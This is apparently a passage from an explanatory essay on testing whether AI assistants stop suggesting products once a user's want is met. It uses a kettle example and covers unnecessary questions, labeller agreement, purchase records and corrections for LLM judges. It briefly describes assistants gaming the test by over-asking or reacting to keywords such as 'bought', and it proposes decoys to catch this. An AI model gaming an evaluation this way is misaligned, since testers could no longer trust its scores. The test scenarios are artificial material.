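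If a test gave full credit for every question, an assistant could score well by asking all the time. Liu avoided this by labelling each question as necessary or unnecessary. A preference question counted as necessary when the user had said they were unsure, and as unnecessary in a matched situation where the memory already contained the answer. A simple program that asked before every step completed every task correctly but asked an average of 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. Another program completed every task without asking any unnecessary questions. Among the 17 language models tested, the more successful ones generally asked fewer unnecessary questions.

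In the kettle test, the assistant does not need to ask a clarifying question after "I bought a kettle on Saturday" unless the prompt contradicts that statement. It should ask one after "The kettle at work is new" if it is about to place an order and the user never said which kitchen the order is for. The results should therefore report unnecessary questions separately from the two error rates.

### Agreeing on whether a want is met

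The table of histories gives each case a correct answer, but readers may disagree with it. For example, "The new kettle is so quick" could refer to a friend's kettle. At least two people should read every history without seeing the intended answer and label the want as open, met or unclear. Raw agreement can make the labels look more reliable than they are. If both readers label 80% of histories as met and the rest as open, they would agree on 68% by chance, so 84% agreement is only halfway from chance to perfect. Histories that the readers label differently belong in a separate group, where asking the user may be the right answer.

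The histories by Lu and colleagues include a case with a doubtful answer key. A user says they have got into jasmine tea, later buys some as a birthday present for a sister, and then asks what to get for themselves. The key marks jasmine tea as wrong, even though the user had said they liked it and buying it for a sister didn't change that. On ten cases of this kind, one agent scored 0 and the other scored 1. The researchers acknowledge that the key was strict.

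### Checking against real purchases

Purchase records can replace some of these judgements. *BehaviorMem* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used more than three years of records from 1,194 users of the shopping service Taobao. It gave memory systems a user's history up to a certain point, then scored their predictions against what the user did next. Its labels count purchases, favourites, items put in a cart and some long browsing as interest. People may keep browsing kettles after buying one, so a test of fulfilled goals would do better to count only purchases, excluding returns and gifts where the records identify them.

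In *Learning to Forget*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured false continuation on the shopping site Tmall in two ways. The first was the share of recommendations that fell in the same narrow category as the user's last purchase before that category's usual repurchase time had passed. The second was the share of users' stated reasons for rejecting a recommendation that were "already purchased". Their model gives a category less weight after a purchase and restores the weight as the predicted repurchase time approaches.

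| Change to Tmall's recommender | Recommendations repeating the last purchase's category | Change in share of "already purchased" complaints | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | | |
| Fixed waiting period after a purchase | 7.7% | −31.9% | −0.3% |
| Learned repurchase times | 4.1% | −74.5% | +0.9% |

A shop that never showed the same category twice would score perfectly on both measures of repetition, so the sales column is needed as a rough check on false retirement. The researchers attribute the loss under the fixed waiting period to suppressing too much. The complaint measure is a share of all complaints, so it would also fall if users started complaining more about something else. Unlike clicks, however, it comes directly from users. Another model in the same study raised clicks by 0.8%, but the share of complaints about repetition rose by 11.0%.

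Purchase records work better for goods people rebuy often, such as detergent, than for durable goods such as kettles. The Tmall data cover about five months, so they can't confirm the model's predicted gaps of more than 300 days for goods such as refrigerators. When a user had bought from a category only once, the researchers filled in a gap at least as long as the platform's average. A missing second purchase is also weak evidence, because the person may have bought the item elsewhere. For durable goods, asking a sample of users what they own would be a more reliable check.

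### Correcting the judge's mistakes

Replies to open requests are free text, so a tester would probably have another language model decide whether each one suggests a kettle. Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a low rate. Suppose it catches 90% of real false continuations (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of other replies (its specificity). For assistant B, whose true rate is 5%, the judge flags 4.5% of replies correctly and 9.5% wrongly, for a total of 14%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction:

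true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.14 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8, or 5%. The sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from replies that people have also labelled, and the interval for the corrected rate has to include uncertainty from both that sample and the test. In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and a judged rate of 30%, getting an interval narrower than 10 percentage points takes about 200 human labels, even with unlimited test replies.

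Comparing two assistants is riskier, because the judge may be more accurate on one assistant's style than on the other's. Suppose A's true false-continuation rate is 10% and B's is 8%. The judge's sensitivity is 90% for both, but its specificity is 95% for A and 85% for B, perhaps because B often mentions the user's new kettle and the judge mistakes this for a suggestion. Correcting both observed rates with the sensitivity and specificity measured on A gives estimates of 10% for A and 19% for B, so B appears to have nearly twice A's rate when its true rate is lower.

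*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind in real data. On biology questions, using one model's correction for another produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends first checking the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. For one judge, this figure was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. A tester should therefore label a sample from each assistant before relying on any comparison.

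Judges that grade an assistant's memories need the same checks. In the study by Lu and colleagues, two language models checked the same ten memories of gift purchases, and one accepted 1 while the other accepted 9. All ten memories recorded that the item was a present, but the models also had to decide whether a memory could mention the user's own interest in the item. Tests in which the assistant may speak first can avoid much of this problem, because software can record whether the assistant sent a message and which product the message linked to.

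### Cues in the wording

An assistant might pass the test by reacting to keywords instead of understanding the history. If every message showing that a want has been met includes "bought" or "new", the assistant can learn to stop suggesting a product whenever one of those words appears near its name. The test should therefore include decoys such as "I bought my sister a kettle on Saturday" and "My neighbour's new kettle is so quick", which leave the user's own want for a kettle unmet. It should also include messages that show the want has been met without using those words, such as "No more boiling water in a saucepan."

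Simple programs with known faults can show whether the test would detect such shortcuts. Liu wrote one whose only fault was following outdated memories. It succeeded in 90% of situations, compared with 100% for a faultless program, and failed only where an outdated memory applied. In the kettle test, a program that drops any product the user has "bought" would be right when the user states the purchase, but it would fail on the collector, the sister's present and the broken kettle from May. It would also keep suggesting kettles to the user who only mentions how quick the new one is. An assistant that makes the same errors is probably relying on the word "bought".
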